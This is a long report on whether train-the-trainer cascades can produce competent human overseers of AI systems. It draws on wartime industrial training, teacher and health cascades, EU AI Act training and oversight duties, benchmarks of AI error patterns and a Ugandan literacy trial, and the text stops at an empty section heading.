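# Whether cascade training can produce competent human overseers of deployed AI

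## How cascade training works and what an AI overseer must be able to do

In cascade training, or train-the-trainer, experts teach a skill to a small number of trainers, who teach others, until it reaches the staff who need it. Education ministries and health services have long relied on this method to reach large workforces. Organisations that deploy artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar problem, because they need many employees who can notice and correct an AI system's errors. These employees, called overseers, review the system's outputs and correct them, reject them or escalate them to someone else. The next section covers European Union law on training people who work with AI.

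No published study appears to have measured error-catching skill at each level of an AI training cascade. Researchers have measured how well cascades pass on other skills, mostly in teaching and health care. Separately, researchers have trained people to catch errors, or tested how well they catch them, without using a cascade. Any conclusion about cascades for AI overseers is therefore an inference from these two bodies of work.

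### A three-tier example

In a national programme for primary mathematics teachers in Sierra Leone, one expert trained 30 master trainers, who trained 300 trainers, who taught 12,500 teachers, according to the conference paper *Scaling teacher training In Sierra Leone*. Each level of people trained in a cascade is a tier, or generation, so the master trainers were tier 1, the trainers tier 2 and the teachers tier 3. Some cascades are much longer, such as a Norwegian programme for therapists that reached seven generations.

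The main attraction of cascade training is that a few experts can reach many people. Sierra Leone's seven-day course had about 42 teachers for each trainer. If the one expert had taught every teacher directly in groups of that size, it would have taken about 300 courses, or nearly six years with no days off. Cost is another reason to use a cascade. Wedell (2005), in *Cascading training into the classroom*, describes it as a common choice when there are very many people to train or money is short. Kihwele and Kihwele (2025), in *In-Service Teachers' Perceptions of the Effectiveness of the Cascading Model*, report that education authorities in Tanzania prioritized cascades because resources were scarce.

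Local trainers can also adapt a course to its setting. *Exploring the ‘train the trainer’ model for delivering Making Every Contact Count*, a study of health training, mentions this advantage alongside scale and cost. Because the teaching happens in stages, organisers can in principle check the results at one tier and improve the course before the next. Burns (2014) makes this point in *A Tale of Two Teachers*, an essay otherwise hostile to the method.

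### Wartime origins

Gask, Coupe and Green (2019), citing earlier work by Jacobs, date the first reported cascade to the Second World War in *An evaluation of the implementation of cascade training for suicide prevention*. In August 1940 the United States government set up a service named Training Within Industry to help factories meet a surge in military orders. According to Huntzinger's *The Roots of Lean*, the service first sent consultants to individual plants but soon found that it had far too few. It then adopted what its leaders named the "Multiplier Principle", which was to develop one standard method and train people to teach it to others.

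Bianchi and Giorcelli (2021), in *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions*, describe how the service's staff taught instructors in a fifty-hour course that included practice teaching. The instructors then visited factories and taught supervisors in groups of at most ten, over five two-hour meetings. One of the courses, Job Instruction Training, gave supervisors practice in how to "break in" men on new jobs, as the War Manpower Commission's *More Production Through Training* (1943) put it. These supervisors then became teachers themselves, with new workers as the third tier of learners. By the end of September 1945, the service had issued 1,005,170 certificates for Job Instruction alone.

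It protected quality with scripted manuals. Huntzinger describes how their symbols and typefaces showed trainers what to do, what to stress and even what to write on the blackboard. Every page of the Job Instruction manual carried a reminder to work from the outline, not from memory, and trainers who departed from the text risked losing their licence to teach. The material was also deliberately simple.

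The programme seems to have worked. Bianchi and Giorcelli compared firms that received the training with firms that applied but did not get it, mostly because the service ran short of instructors. Sales at the trained firms were 5.3% higher within a year, and the gain in productivity grew from 6% in the first year to 27% after ten years. This is good evidence that a cascade can deliver something valuable at enormous scale. But the study compares the whole programme with no programme, so it cannot show how much skill was lost between the instructors' course and the factory floor.

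### How a cascade loses quality

That loss is usually called dilution. In the simplest case, a trainer with less time or a weaker grasp of the subject leaves something out, and the next tier cannot pass on what it never heard. Misunderstanding is a different fault and perhaps a worse one, because a learner who missed a rule may know there is a gap, while one who learned a wrong rule will teach it with confidence. Gask and colleagues observe that every retransmission raises the chance that someone will misinterpret a key message.

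Later trainers also tend to know less. Burns notes that the most experienced teachers are usually in the first tier and get the best instruction, often from national or international experts. People further down, according to Burns, learn from colleagues who have only recently acquired the skills themselves. Being good at a task also does not make someone good at teaching it. Sadki (2024), in *Why does cascade training fail?*, adds that only the first layer gets feedback from an expert. Everyone below depends on an immediate trainer, who may miss a subtle mistake and leave it uncorrected.

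Sometimes the next round of training never happens, and this would not be visible in an average for only the people who attended. Burns describes Ismail, a teacher in rural Andhra Pradesh who came back excited from a week-long technology workshop with orders to train the other teachers in his area. He had unreliable computers, exams to prepare for and nobody to help him practise, and he was relieved that no one seemed to remember his training duties. *Impact of a tuberculosis treatment adherence intervention versus usual care* reports similar failures in a trial across 52 clinics. Four clinics sent nobody to the trainers' course, one trainer's clinic had stopped offering tuberculosis care, and another trainer died soon after the course. At four more sites, no health workers had completed the training by the end of the study. The share of health workers trained ranged from 0 to 100% across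 sites, and the main reason for declining was the lack of a stipend.

People can also learn a skill and then be unable to use it at work. Wedell studied a cascade in one Chinese province that was generous by most standards. More than 100 trainers spent three months in Britain learning to train teachers of English to young children, then taught three-week courses at home. Near the end of one course, Wedell asked its 750 teachers about using the new techniques in their own classrooms, and 511 replied. More than half of all 750 named obstacles there. Classes in the province had 40 to 90 pupils, and most tests rewarded formal knowledge of grammar and vocabulary over the speaking skills that the course promoted. The teachers were describing what they expected, since they had not yet gone back to work, but the obstacles were real enough. An AI overseer could have the same problem if they learned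 to compare each output with its source document but had a daily quota that left no time to open the document.

### Is the cascade at fault, or its design?

The best-known defence of cascade training is Hayes's *Cascade training and teachers' professional development* (2000). Hayes accepted that less is understood at each level further down a cascade. But he argued that the problem was "not the cascade model per se" but the way organisers often carry it out (quoted in Sponge ELT's *Article Notes*, 2022). He particularly blamed keeping expertise at the top and teaching by transmission, where the trainer talks and the learners listen.

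Hayes set out five conditions for success. Training should work through experience and reflection. It should be open to reinterpretation, without requiring people to follow prescribed ways of working rigidly. Expertise should spread as widely as possible through the system, a cross-section of the people affected should help prepare the materials, and responsibility should move away from the centre. His example was a project for primary English teachers in Sri Lanka.

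Burns is more critical, arguing that the approach itself runs against how teachers learn because it depends on short workshops for large groups and ends when the workshop does. She still thinks a cascade is more likely to work when there is accountability and support at every level, the skill is simple, and intensive support follows the course. The two therefore disagree less than it seems, since both would reject a series of lectures with no follow-up. Burns's condition that the skill be simple is the difficult one for AI oversight. Teaching someone to break a job into four steps for a new factory worker is fairly simple, but teaching them to spot a plausible falsehood in an AI system's report probably isn't.

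Studies in health care and teaching give Hayes some support. In Nigeria, senior health workers without specialist psychiatric training taught frontline staff to care for women with depression around childbirth. *Cascade training for scaling up care for perinatal depression in primary care* reports that, with support, they taught the material faithfully. The frontline staff's knowledge rose and had not dropped significantly six months later. *The transfer of content knowledge in a cascade model of professional development* found that subject knowledge was generally passed on successfully in a programme where mentors watched how trainers and teachers used it. Both programmes had the outside support that Ismail lacked.

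Hayes's welcome for reinterpretation conflicts with the wartime ban on any deviation. Gask and colleagues describe the same conflict, which McDevitt noticed in teacher training in Botswana. Letting teachers adapt a course to local needs can compromise the message that reaches the last tier. Fidelity is how closely a taught practice matches what its designers intended, and it has two parts that people often confuse. Adherence is whether a person carried out the prescribed steps, and competence is how skilfully they did so. An overseer who opens the source document and compares every figure, but misses a wrong one, has adhered to the procedure without carrying it out competently. A script like the wartime manuals can secure adherence, which may be nearly enough for a simple task.

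Organisers can respond to dilution with fidelity checks and coaching. A fidelity check measures what trainers or staff actually do against a set standard, by observation, recording or test. Coaching is repeated feedback on real work, given to one person or a small group after the initial course. Checks alone don't correct the faults they find. Without checks, coaching depends on the coach's own idea of good practice, which may itself have drifted.

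### A simple model of retention

Sadki expresses the pessimistic case as a formula, K_n = K × α^n, where K is the expert's knowledge and K_n is what remains at level n. (His text describes α as the percentage lost at each layer, but the formula works only if α is the share kept.) If each handover kept 80% of the knowledge, an illustrative figure that doesn't come from a study, three handovers would leave 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

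Now suppose that after each handover somebody compares the new learners with the original standard and coaches them until they have closed half of the gap. The first handover lowers skill from 100% to 80%, and coaching raises it to 90%. The second lowers it from 90% to 72%, and closing half of the 28-point gap raises it to 86%. If the trainer's level is x, the learner ends at 0.8x + ½(1 − 0.8x) = 0.5 + 0.4x. Over many handovers, skill settles near 83%, where coaching restores exactly what each handover loses.

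The result depends on what the checker compares learners with. Trainers who can compare learners only with their own version of the skill can restore half of what was lost in the latest handover, but not what they never had themselves. Each handover then keeps 90% of the trainer's skill, so the decline slows but continues.

| Handovers | No checking | Checks against the original standard | Checks against the trainer's own level |
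|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 64% | 86% | 81% |
| 3 | 51% | 84% | 73% |
| Many | towards 0% | about 83% | towards 0% |

The two kinds of checking look identical after one handover, so studying a single tier could not distinguish them. Researchers would need to study at least two handovers, preferably more, to see whether quality is settling or still falling.

The model is crude because it treats skill as a single quantity, treats every handover as equally lossy, and allows no learner to overtake a teacher. It also lets skill fall to zero, although untrained people would usually have some. Even so, it suggests checking whether measured quality in real cascades keeps falling from tier to tier or levels off, and what the organisers were doing where it levelled off.

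### What an overseer has to do

An overseer's skill has two measures. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs the overseer catches, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs the overseer rejects.

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and its overseer has a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 10%.

| | 50 wrong outputs | 950 correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
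| Overseer rejects | 30 caught | 95 false alarms |
| Overseer accepts | 20 missed | 855 rightly accepted |

The overseer has rejected 125 outputs, and about three in four of those were fine, because errors are so rare that 10% of the good outputs is more than 60% of the bad ones. Overall accuracy is a poor guide for the same reason. This overseer makes the right decision on 88.5% of the 1,000 outputs, while someone who approves everything without reading it scores 95% but catches no errors.

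If the hit rate falls from 60% to 40%, the overseer misses 30 wrong outputs instead of 20. In the retention model, two unchecked handovers would cause about that drop, to 38% (60% × 0.8 × 0.8), if hit rates shrink in proportion to skill. They may not, because people with no training might already catch some errors. If they catch 30%, a cascade can lose only the other 30 points, and three unchecked handovers would leave a hit rate of about 45%. A study therefore can't measure what the training added unless it also tests untrained staff.

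Evaluators have to measure both numbers together, because a course can raise the hit rate just by making people suspicious. Suppose that after training the same overseer catches 80% of the errors but also rejects 30% of the correct outputs. The overseer now catches 10 more errors but raises 190 more false alarms. In a hospital or a benefits office, each false alarm takes up staff time, and staff who keep finding that the system was right may well start to check less carefully.

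It is also not obvious where an overseer should look for errors. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities of AI systems as "jagged", meaning that leading systems may do well at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. An overseer who focuses mostly on the parts that a person would find hard could miss errors in the easy parts.

The AI system also affects the person checking it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it (an error of omission). A clerk makes the first error by refusing a claim on an AI's recommendation despite evidence in the file that the claim is valid. A nurse makes the second by not checking for a dangerous combination of drugs because an AI tool that screens medical records raised no alert. Both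 errors lower the hit rate, but avoiding them takes somewhat different habits. An overseer has to weigh bad advice against the evidence, but can catch an omission only by searching for problems independently. A test made up entirely of wrong recommendations would measure little of an overseer's ability to do that search.

Knowing about AI is different from being able to oversee it. A person may be able to explain that language models sometimes invent sources, pass a quiz on the subject, and then approve a report with an invented source in it. Knowledge may well help, and testing people on outputs whose correctness the testers already know would show whether it does and by how much. Evaluations of cascades often omit the equivalent step, which is checking whether teachers' lessons improved. In Sierra Leone, more than 7,500 participants took a test before and after the course, and their knowledge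 of how to teach numeracy improved, but this doesn't show that their lessons did. Burns complains that many programmes don't even measure knowledge and instead count success by the number of teachers trained.

### Reading effect sizes

Studies of training use different tests, and a five-point gain may be large on one and trivial on another, so researchers often report effects in standard deviations (SD), which measure how spread out scores are. They divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the SD. If untrained staff average 50 on a test with an SD of 10, and trained staff average 55, the effect is 0.5 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person then scores higher than about 69% of the untrained group. That share is about 58% for an effect of 0.2 SD and about 84% for 1 SD.

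The size of a gain in standard deviations (SDs) depends on how much scores vary within the group. A five-point gain is 0.5 SD in a group with an SD of 10 and a full SD in a more uniform group with an SD of 5, even though the second group learned no more than the first. Converting gains to SDs also doesn't make different skills comparable. A course that raises knowledge of AI by 0.5 SD may not change the hit rate.

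## European Union training duties and how AI courses are passed down

European Union law treats knowing about AI and being able to oversee it as separate matters. Article 4 of the AI Act, the Union's main law on AI, sets a general duty on staff knowledge that covers almost any organisation using AI at work. Articles 14 and 26 deal with human oversight and apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. None of the three sets a hit rate, a test or a number of training hours.

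### Article 4 and its amendment

Article 4 of the AI Act binds providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, who use them in their work. From 2 February 2025, both had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and anyone else operating AI on their behalf. AI literacy means the skills, knowledge and understanding to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks. The Act did not define "sufficient". *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers the European Commission published in 2025, explained that employers did not have to measure what their staff knew or obtain certificates, and could keep an internal record of training instead. However, a company whose employees used ChatGPT to write advertisements had to tell them about specific risks such as hallucination, where a model presents something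 false as true.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed replacing the binding duty on organisations with encouragement, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. On 7 May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, provisionally agreed to keep the duty but change it from ensuring AI literacy to supporting its development. Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's client alert, records that Parliament endorsed the text on 16 June and the Council adopted it on 29 June.

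The final version, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has been in force since 27 July 2026. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking into account what their staff already know and where they will use the system. Under a new sentence, they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The duty is still binding, but an employer whose staff learn very little from a course has not necessarily broken it. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which advises it, must recommend common objectives.

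### Oversight of high-risk systems

Article 14 is mostly a rule about design. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply a high-risk system in a form that lets its overseers understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

Awareness is a modest requirement, since an overseer can know about the bias and still give in to it. Experiments on whether training reduces the bias are covered later. The article also requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, but it doesn't specify how many errors they should catch or how many false alarms would be acceptable.

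For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, Article 14 bars deployers from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, except in some police, border and asylum work. The overseer in the earlier example had a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 10%. Two such people judging independently would catch 84% of the wrong matches (1 − 0.4 × 0.4), but they would also block 19% of the correct ones (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). Two colleagues taught by the same trainer may not be independent, however. If that trainer never mentioned that blurred images produce false matches, both may miss the same ones, and the second check would then add much less than calculated here.

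According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Article 26 defines none of these terms. A person who had finished a course but couldn't catch errors would have training without competence, at least in the ordinary sense of the words. Support arguably includes time, so a deployer that sets too high a quota might fall short even if its training were excellent.

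The article leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources, and it does not prevent them from using a cascade. The Commission's 2025 guidance did rule out relying on the system's instructions for use. Some organisations seem to do even less. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that treat an organisational chart as sufficient proof of human oversight, though a chart does not show whether the people with authority can spot a mistake.

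The 2026 amendment postponed both articles without changing their wording. The main date for high-risk systems had been 2 August 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legislators attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. Systems on the market before those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Commission may also limit Article 14 for some regulated products where product law already gives equivalent protection.

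The Commission could still supply the missing definitions. It must write guidelines on the high-risk requirements, and the amendment added Article 26 to the articles those guidelines must cover.

### How organisations pass AI training down

The Commission has collected examples of AI training since February 2025. The EU AI Office's *Living Repository of AI Literacy Practices* (2025) listed 28 by April of that year, all from organisations that had signed a voluntary pledge on AI. The European Commission's *Revamped repository of AI literacy practices* (2025) reported more than 40 by November, including workshops, formal courses and peer learning. The Commission neither endorses nor evaluates the examples, and copying one does not prove compliance.

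One of the fuller entries comes from AI & Partners, a Dutch technology firm with 16 to 49 employees. It teaches different material to managers, technical teams, lawyers, personnel staff and frontline employees through self-paced modules, workshops and scenario-based exercises. The firm monitors the results with literacy assessments, user feedback and engagement measures. It also evaluates whether people can apply what they learned to realistic situations, which comes closest to a test of oversight. But the firm reports a "substantial" impact without giving scores, and its entry mentions neither the hours of training nor whether the scenarios contained wrong AI outputs for staff to find. The entry is useful as an example of measurement, but it does not show how a cascade works because it describes no chain of trainers.

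Champion networks look more like cascades. CEC European Managers (2025), a confederation of managers' organisations, includes them in a list of literacy practices. The full entry is "Internal ambassadors promoting AI literacy across departments." This would be a two-tier cascade if experts train the ambassadors and the ambassadors train their colleagues. But the ambassadors might only advertise courses and answer occasional questions, and the entry doesn't specify any hours, materials or tests that would show which is meant. A later section describes the more definite job that Kenyan clinics gave peer champions.

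An interview published by INCO, an organisation involved in AI training, describes a train-the-trainer programme for AI, which implies at least two tiers. The interviewee argues that teaching is a great way to learn because trainers constantly learn from their students. This is plausible, but only those who teach would benefit in this way, and most overseers in most workplaces would be in the last tier, which teaches nobody.

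The Commission offers its own staff separate packages of courses for general staff, managers and developers, and holds regular question sessions on using AI in daily work. It also runs a community of practice in which anyone can put a question to AI experts. Sadki complains that only the first layer of a cascade gets expert feedback. Adding a similar forum to a cascade could address this by letting frontline overseers check doubtful points with an expert directly, although they would still need to recognise that they had something to ask.

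Velasco, Pal and Schneider (2026), in *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, conclude that no published evidence shows any AI literacy programme, public or private, doing what Article 4 calls for. They offer three explanations. Companies mostly train people to use AI productively rather than to recognise when it fails. Course sellers face no minimum quality standard. The validated tests of AI literacy were built for students and the general public, not for people at work. Their conclusion concerns literacy, which should be easier to show than an improved hit rate.

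### Why course content ages

In AI courses, lessons about which errors to look for depend on the errors the system makes, and those change with each model. A course on training new factory workers had this problem to a lesser degree.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly this can happen. In May and June 2026, the Google researchers wrote questions that people find simple, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. They kept a question only if at least one of five then-current AI models got it wrong at least once in four tries. By late July they had added close variants of each question, and the final test had 544 questions in 136 families of four. They then tried it on 18 models, 16 of which came out after they had finished collecting questions. The best five answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

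A trainer who chose these questions in June to show staff what AI gets wrong would have found most of them out of date by November, at least for staff using the leading models. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the change, because a question could qualify after a single failure, so the older models may have answered many of them correctly most of the time. But successive versions of one company's model also differed greatly on the same questions. The table gives the share of question families in which each of two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable would answer all four variants correctly on all four tries.

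| Type of question | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and step-by-step procedures | 71% | 83% |
| Reasoning and language | 82% | 83% |
| Space and position | 33% | 74% |
| Vision | 31% | 62% |

An overseer trained on the older version would have had good reason to distrust almost anything involving position. With the newer version, that habit would cause more false alarms for each error caught. Reasoning and language would need about as much attention as before.

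The pattern of errors can change even when the model stays the same. Many systems have a setting for how much reasoning they do before answering, and less reasoning is usually cheaper. When Kelly and colleagues turned it from high to low on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, consistent success on mathematics and procedures fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while on vision it fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. An employer who lowered that setting to save money could immediately make a course on the system's weak points obsolete, and might not tell the trainers.

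Common sense is a poor substitute for up-to-date material. In the same study, people did worst on mathematics and procedures and best on vision, while the models did the reverse. Visual mistakes made up 73% of the models' wrong answers. Overseers also can't rely on a system to sound unsure when it is wrong. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the cases they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. The researchers did not check how often the models hedged when they were right, so hedging may not be a useful warning even for Anthropic's models. A few correct answers are also weak evidence that a system is reliable, because a model that failed one question usually got its close variants right.

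Some weaknesses last longer or appear in many models at once. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual perception, contained 461 questions out of 2,876 that none of eight models solved in three runs. Counting was the worst category. A later update added GPT-6 Astra, which did best on most abilities but trailed a rival on colour perception. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures on visual reasoning by cause. When at least five models failed the same task, typically 80% of those models failed for the same reason. A lesson on checking any count taken from an image could therefore still be useful after a change of supplier, though it would be of little use to someone who reviews written reports.

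Cascades make the ageing worse because they take time. Suppose experts write a course in January and each of three tiers takes two months to organise and teach. The frontline staff finish at the end of June with examples that are six months old, about as long as the leading models took to answer most of the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* correctly. Scripts like the wartime manuals would not help, since a trainer could follow January's script perfectly and teach only errors that the models no longer make. It would make more sense to use the cascade for lasting habits, such as comparing each figure with its source, and have the experts send the current list of errors to every tier at once.

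### A flexible duty or a tested standard

Legislators softened Article 4 partly to help small firms. In the recitals, which explain the reasons for a law, the European Union states that strict obligations would not suit every kind of provider and deployer, and that they burden smaller enterprises in particular. Training needs also differ between jobs. A copywriter who uses a chatbot and a bank employee who reviews AI credit scores have little to learn in common, so a single exam would be either too hard for the copywriter or too easy for the bank employee. Course content also goes out of date, which the Commission cited in 2025 when it declined to set strict requirements for such a fast-moving technology.

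Small firms would also struggle to test overseers on enough errors to measure their hit rates precisely. If an overseer catches 12 of 20 errors planted in a test, the measured hit rate is 60%, but the true rate could be from about 40% to 80%. Narrowing the range to ten percentage points either way takes about 90 errors. If the test had the same 5% error rate as the earlier example, the overseer would have to review 1,800 outputs. Firms that use the same system could pool their results, which would show whether a course works but reveal little about any one employee.

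Under a flexible duty, attendance is the easiest thing to record, but the last tier can have full attendance and still learn almost nothing. Velasco and colleagues propose varying the requirement by role. A record of awareness training would be enough for most people, while anyone overseeing a high-risk system would need a documented assessment of competence, repeated at least once a year or whenever the system changes. They oppose certificates for now, arguing that there is no validated way to measure what people have learned and that a certificate would make untested courses look rigorous.

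Their division by role seems right. The case for flexibility is strong for general literacy but much weaker for oversight, where a missed error can deprive someone of a job or a loan. A standard for overseers could leave the course content open and require deployers to test overseers on recent outputs of the system they actually use, including known errors, and to record both the hit rate and the false alarm rate. Deployers will already have some of the material for these tests, because Article 26 requires them to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, but someone would still have to establish which logged outputs were wrong. The Commission could recommend this method in its guidelines before the first high-risk duties start in December 2027, but the law does not oblige it to.

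## One Ugandan literacy programme taught by experts and by cascade

Bianchi and Giorcelli could compare the wartime factory courses only with no training at all, so they could not measure what the cascade lost. A trial in northern Uganda comes closer to measuring that loss. *Making the Grade* (Kerwin and Thornton, 2019) compares a literacy programme whose designers trained the teachers themselves with a cheaper version in which the designers trained government staff, who then trained the teachers. After a year, the first version had raised pupils' reading scores by 0.64 SD and the cheaper one by only 0.13 SD. A later, larger trial found more favourable results for the cheaper version.

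### The two versions

The Northern Uganda Literacy Project teaches children in the Lango region to read and write in their own language, Leblango, before they learn to do so in English. In 2009, more than 80% of pupils there could not read a single word of a paragraph at the end of their second year. Mango Tree, a Ugandan company that makes educational tools, developed the programme and refined it in pilot schools until 2012.

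Ugandan teachers typically point to a word on the board, say it and have the class repeat it, sometimes for many minutes. Mango Tree wanted them to teach the sounds of letters instead, to cover only 16 of the 25 letters in the first year, and to follow a scripted plan for each literacy lesson. Teachers therefore had to give up a familiar method as well as learn a new one.

Uganda already trains its working teachers by cascade. Trainers teach government tutors, who run workshops for teachers and visit their classrooms. *Teacher Effectiveness in Africa* (Buhl-Wiggers, Kerwin and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier research which found that much of the tutors' training was too short for them to really understand the methods. In the full version of the project, Mango Tree's staff trained the teachers directly. In the cheaper version, they trained the tutors (tier 1), who then trained the teachers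 (tier 2). The tutors had all the project's training materials, as well as instructional videos and solar-powered DVD players.

| | Full version | Cheaper version |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers' trainers | Mango Tree staff | Government tutors |
| Course before each term | 3–5 days, residential | 3–5 days, non-residential |
| Saturday workshops per term | 2 | 2 |
| Support visits per term | 5 (3 by Mango Tree, 2 by tutors) | 2 (by tutors) |
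| Slates and wall clocks | Yes | No |
| Cost per pupil per year | $19.88 | $7.14 |

The cheaper version cost 64% less than the full one. About three quarters of the saving came from training and support, and only about a tenth from clocks and slates (small chalkboards for writing practice). The rest was $1.86 per pupil for parent meetings, which are included only in the full version's costs.

### Results after one year

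Of 99 schools, 38 met Mango Tree's conditions for taking part. Schools had to be accessible by road all year, for example, and have a head teacher whom the local tutor considered "engaged". Head teachers also had to assign their two best teachers to the first-year classes. Both versions therefore started in fairly favourable conditions. The schools' representatives then drew tokens from an urn to decide which schools would get the full version, the cheaper version or neither.

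Examiners tested 1,900 first-year pupils near the start of the 2013 school year and retested 1,481 of them at the end. The examiners did not know which version of the programme each school had received. The table shows how many standard deviations (SDs) ahead of pupils in schools without the programme each group finished. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result, one that would arise less than 5% of the time if the programme had no effect.

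| Skill | Full version | Cheaper version |
|---|---|---|
| Reading overall | +0.64* | +0.13 |
| Naming letters | +1.01* | +0.41 |
| Recognising familiar words | +0.37* | 0.00 |
| Reading a passage aloud | +0.48* | +0.07 |
| Understanding the passage | +0.45* | +0.05 |
| Writing overall | +0.45 | −0.16 |
| Writing their family name | +0.92* | +0.44* |
| Writing their given name | +1.31* | +0.45* |
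| Story: sentence fluency | +0.38 | −0.33 |
| Story: voice | +0.15 | −0.31* |
| Story: presentation | +0.14 | −0.33* |

The cheaper version helped most on the simplest tasks. Pupils without the programme scored about 6 on naming letters, compared with about 10 in the cheaper version and 15 in the full one. The gain from 6 to 10 is somewhat uncertain, since a difference that large would arise by chance about 11% of the time. The cheaper version made almost no difference on real words and sentences.

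With so few schools, a non-significant result is weak evidence that a version had no effect. The cheaper version could have raised overall reading by up to about 0.3 SD without the trial detecting it. But the direct comparison between the two versions doesn't have this problem, because the full version's leads of 0.51 SD in reading and 0.61 SD in writing were both significant.

The cheaper version seems to have held back pupils' writing, a skill they had barely begun to acquire. Examiners asked pupils to write about what they liked to do with their friends and marked the result in seven categories. Pupils taught under the cheaper version scored lower than those in untreated schools in all seven, but only the losses in voice and presentation were significant, and they remained so after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. The loss of 0.33 SD in sentence fluency, the most direct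 measure of writing sentences, was not significant (p = 0.104). Few pupils could write a story at all. On a five-point scale, those without the programme averaged 0.27 for sentence fluency and 0.18 for presentation, so a loss of 0.33 SD amounts to a fifth of a point or less.

Writing scores rose by 0.31 SD over the year in schools with the cheaper version of the programme, and by 0.47 SD in untreated schools. Testing only the cheaper version's pupils before and after the course would have made it look like a modest success, because it would not have shown that untreated pupils improved more.

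Which version looked like better value also depended on the skill tested. The cheaper cascade version improved knowledge of letter names by 0.057 SD per dollar, compared with 0.051 for the full version, but it improved overall reading by only 0.018 SD per dollar, compared with 0.032.

### How a checklist would have rated them

Kerwin and Thornton also described both versions using a standard list of 51 indicators for teacher-training programmes, developed by Arancibia, Popova and Evans. The indicators include who the trainers are and whether there are follow-up visits. The two versions differed on three of the 51, or about 6%. Among the 26 programmes described with the same list, the average pair differed on 53% of the indicators, and no pair was more alike than these two versions.

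A list like this gives every difference the same weight. Replacing expert trainers with newly trained tutors changes one entry, from "primary or secondary teachers" to "local government official", and neither entry shows whether the trainer can demonstrate a good lesson or notice what is wrong with a bad one. Nobody could tell from the list whether the change in trainer mattered far more than a dozen other entries or not at all.

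Better records of delivery would not have solved the problem either. Mango Tree wrote weekly work plans and activity reports, which noted lapses such as a tutor who did not teach every day of a course. Kerwin and Thornton found no systematic difference between the versions in how closely people followed the plan. The tutors delivered roughly what they had agreed to, but pupils in the cascade version still learned much less.

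An employer could easily make the same mistake with AI oversight. Suppose experts train the claims staff in one office, and colleagues who have just finished the course train those in another. Both offices could have full attendance and the same modules, manuals and hours on record, so the employer would have no reason to suspect that one group catches far fewer errors. The internal record that the Commission accepted as evidence of AI literacy would have this weakness.

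### Why the cheaper version did worse

Observers watched 440 literacy lessons over the year and recorded what teachers and pupils did. Teachers spent 38% of lesson time on reading in the full version and 37% in the cheaper one, compared with 32% in schools without the programme. The cheaper version's teachers spent slightly more time on writing than the full version's, so the amount of teaching was not the problem.

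Kerwin and Thornton conclude that class time was less productive in the cheaper version than in the full one. An hour of reading instruction raised scores by 0.012 SD in the full version, 0.004 in the cheaper one and 0.003 in schools without the programme. For writing, the cheaper version was the least productive of the three, at 0.007 SD an hour against 0.011 in the untreated schools. But these figures are test gains divided by hours, and because the hours were so similar, they add little to the test results.

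The pupils' activities during lessons are more informative. When classes were writing, pupils in the full version were composing their own text in about 38% of observations, compared with 21% in the cheaper version and 14% without the programme. Pupils in the cheaper version did more "air-writing", tracing letters with a finger. They also seem to have spent less time writing sentences than pupils without the programme, though that difference could be due to chance. Teachers in the full version moved around the classroom more and kept more of the class involved.

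The paper offers three explanations for these patterns, and all three could be true. One is that teachers may have shifted their effort towards whatever the programme made easier to teach. If the new method made letters and names much easier to teach but helped little with stories, stories would get less attention.

The cheaper version may also have lacked something that the other parts needed to work. A teacher can review the writing of more than 100 pupils far more easily on slates than on paper, so a lesson plan that assumes slates may be of little use without them. Kerwin and Thornton found some evidence for this idea. A simple statistical model that gave each classroom activity its own separate effect explained less than 4% of the gap between the versions, while models that allowed activities to work in combination explained up to 18% of the gap in reading and 43% in writing. This evidence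 is fairly weak, because the observations covered only 72 teachers and flexible models can find accidental patterns in such small groups. Kerwin and Thornton checked for this, but their two flexible methods still disagreed widely about how well classroom activities predicted writing scores.

The last explanation is that performance drops at first when people replace an old method with a new one. A teacher who has stopped leading the chant but can't yet teach letter sounds well may be worse than before. With practice and feedback, the teacher recovers and then does better than with the old method. Teachers in the full version had up to 15 visits a year to help them through this dip. Teachers in the cheaper version had six, and may still have been in the dip when the year ended. This fits the results, since the cheaper version did reasonably well on easy skills and badly on hard ones. But the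 examiners tested pupils only at the start and end of the year, so nobody saw scores fall and recover.

### Several changes at once

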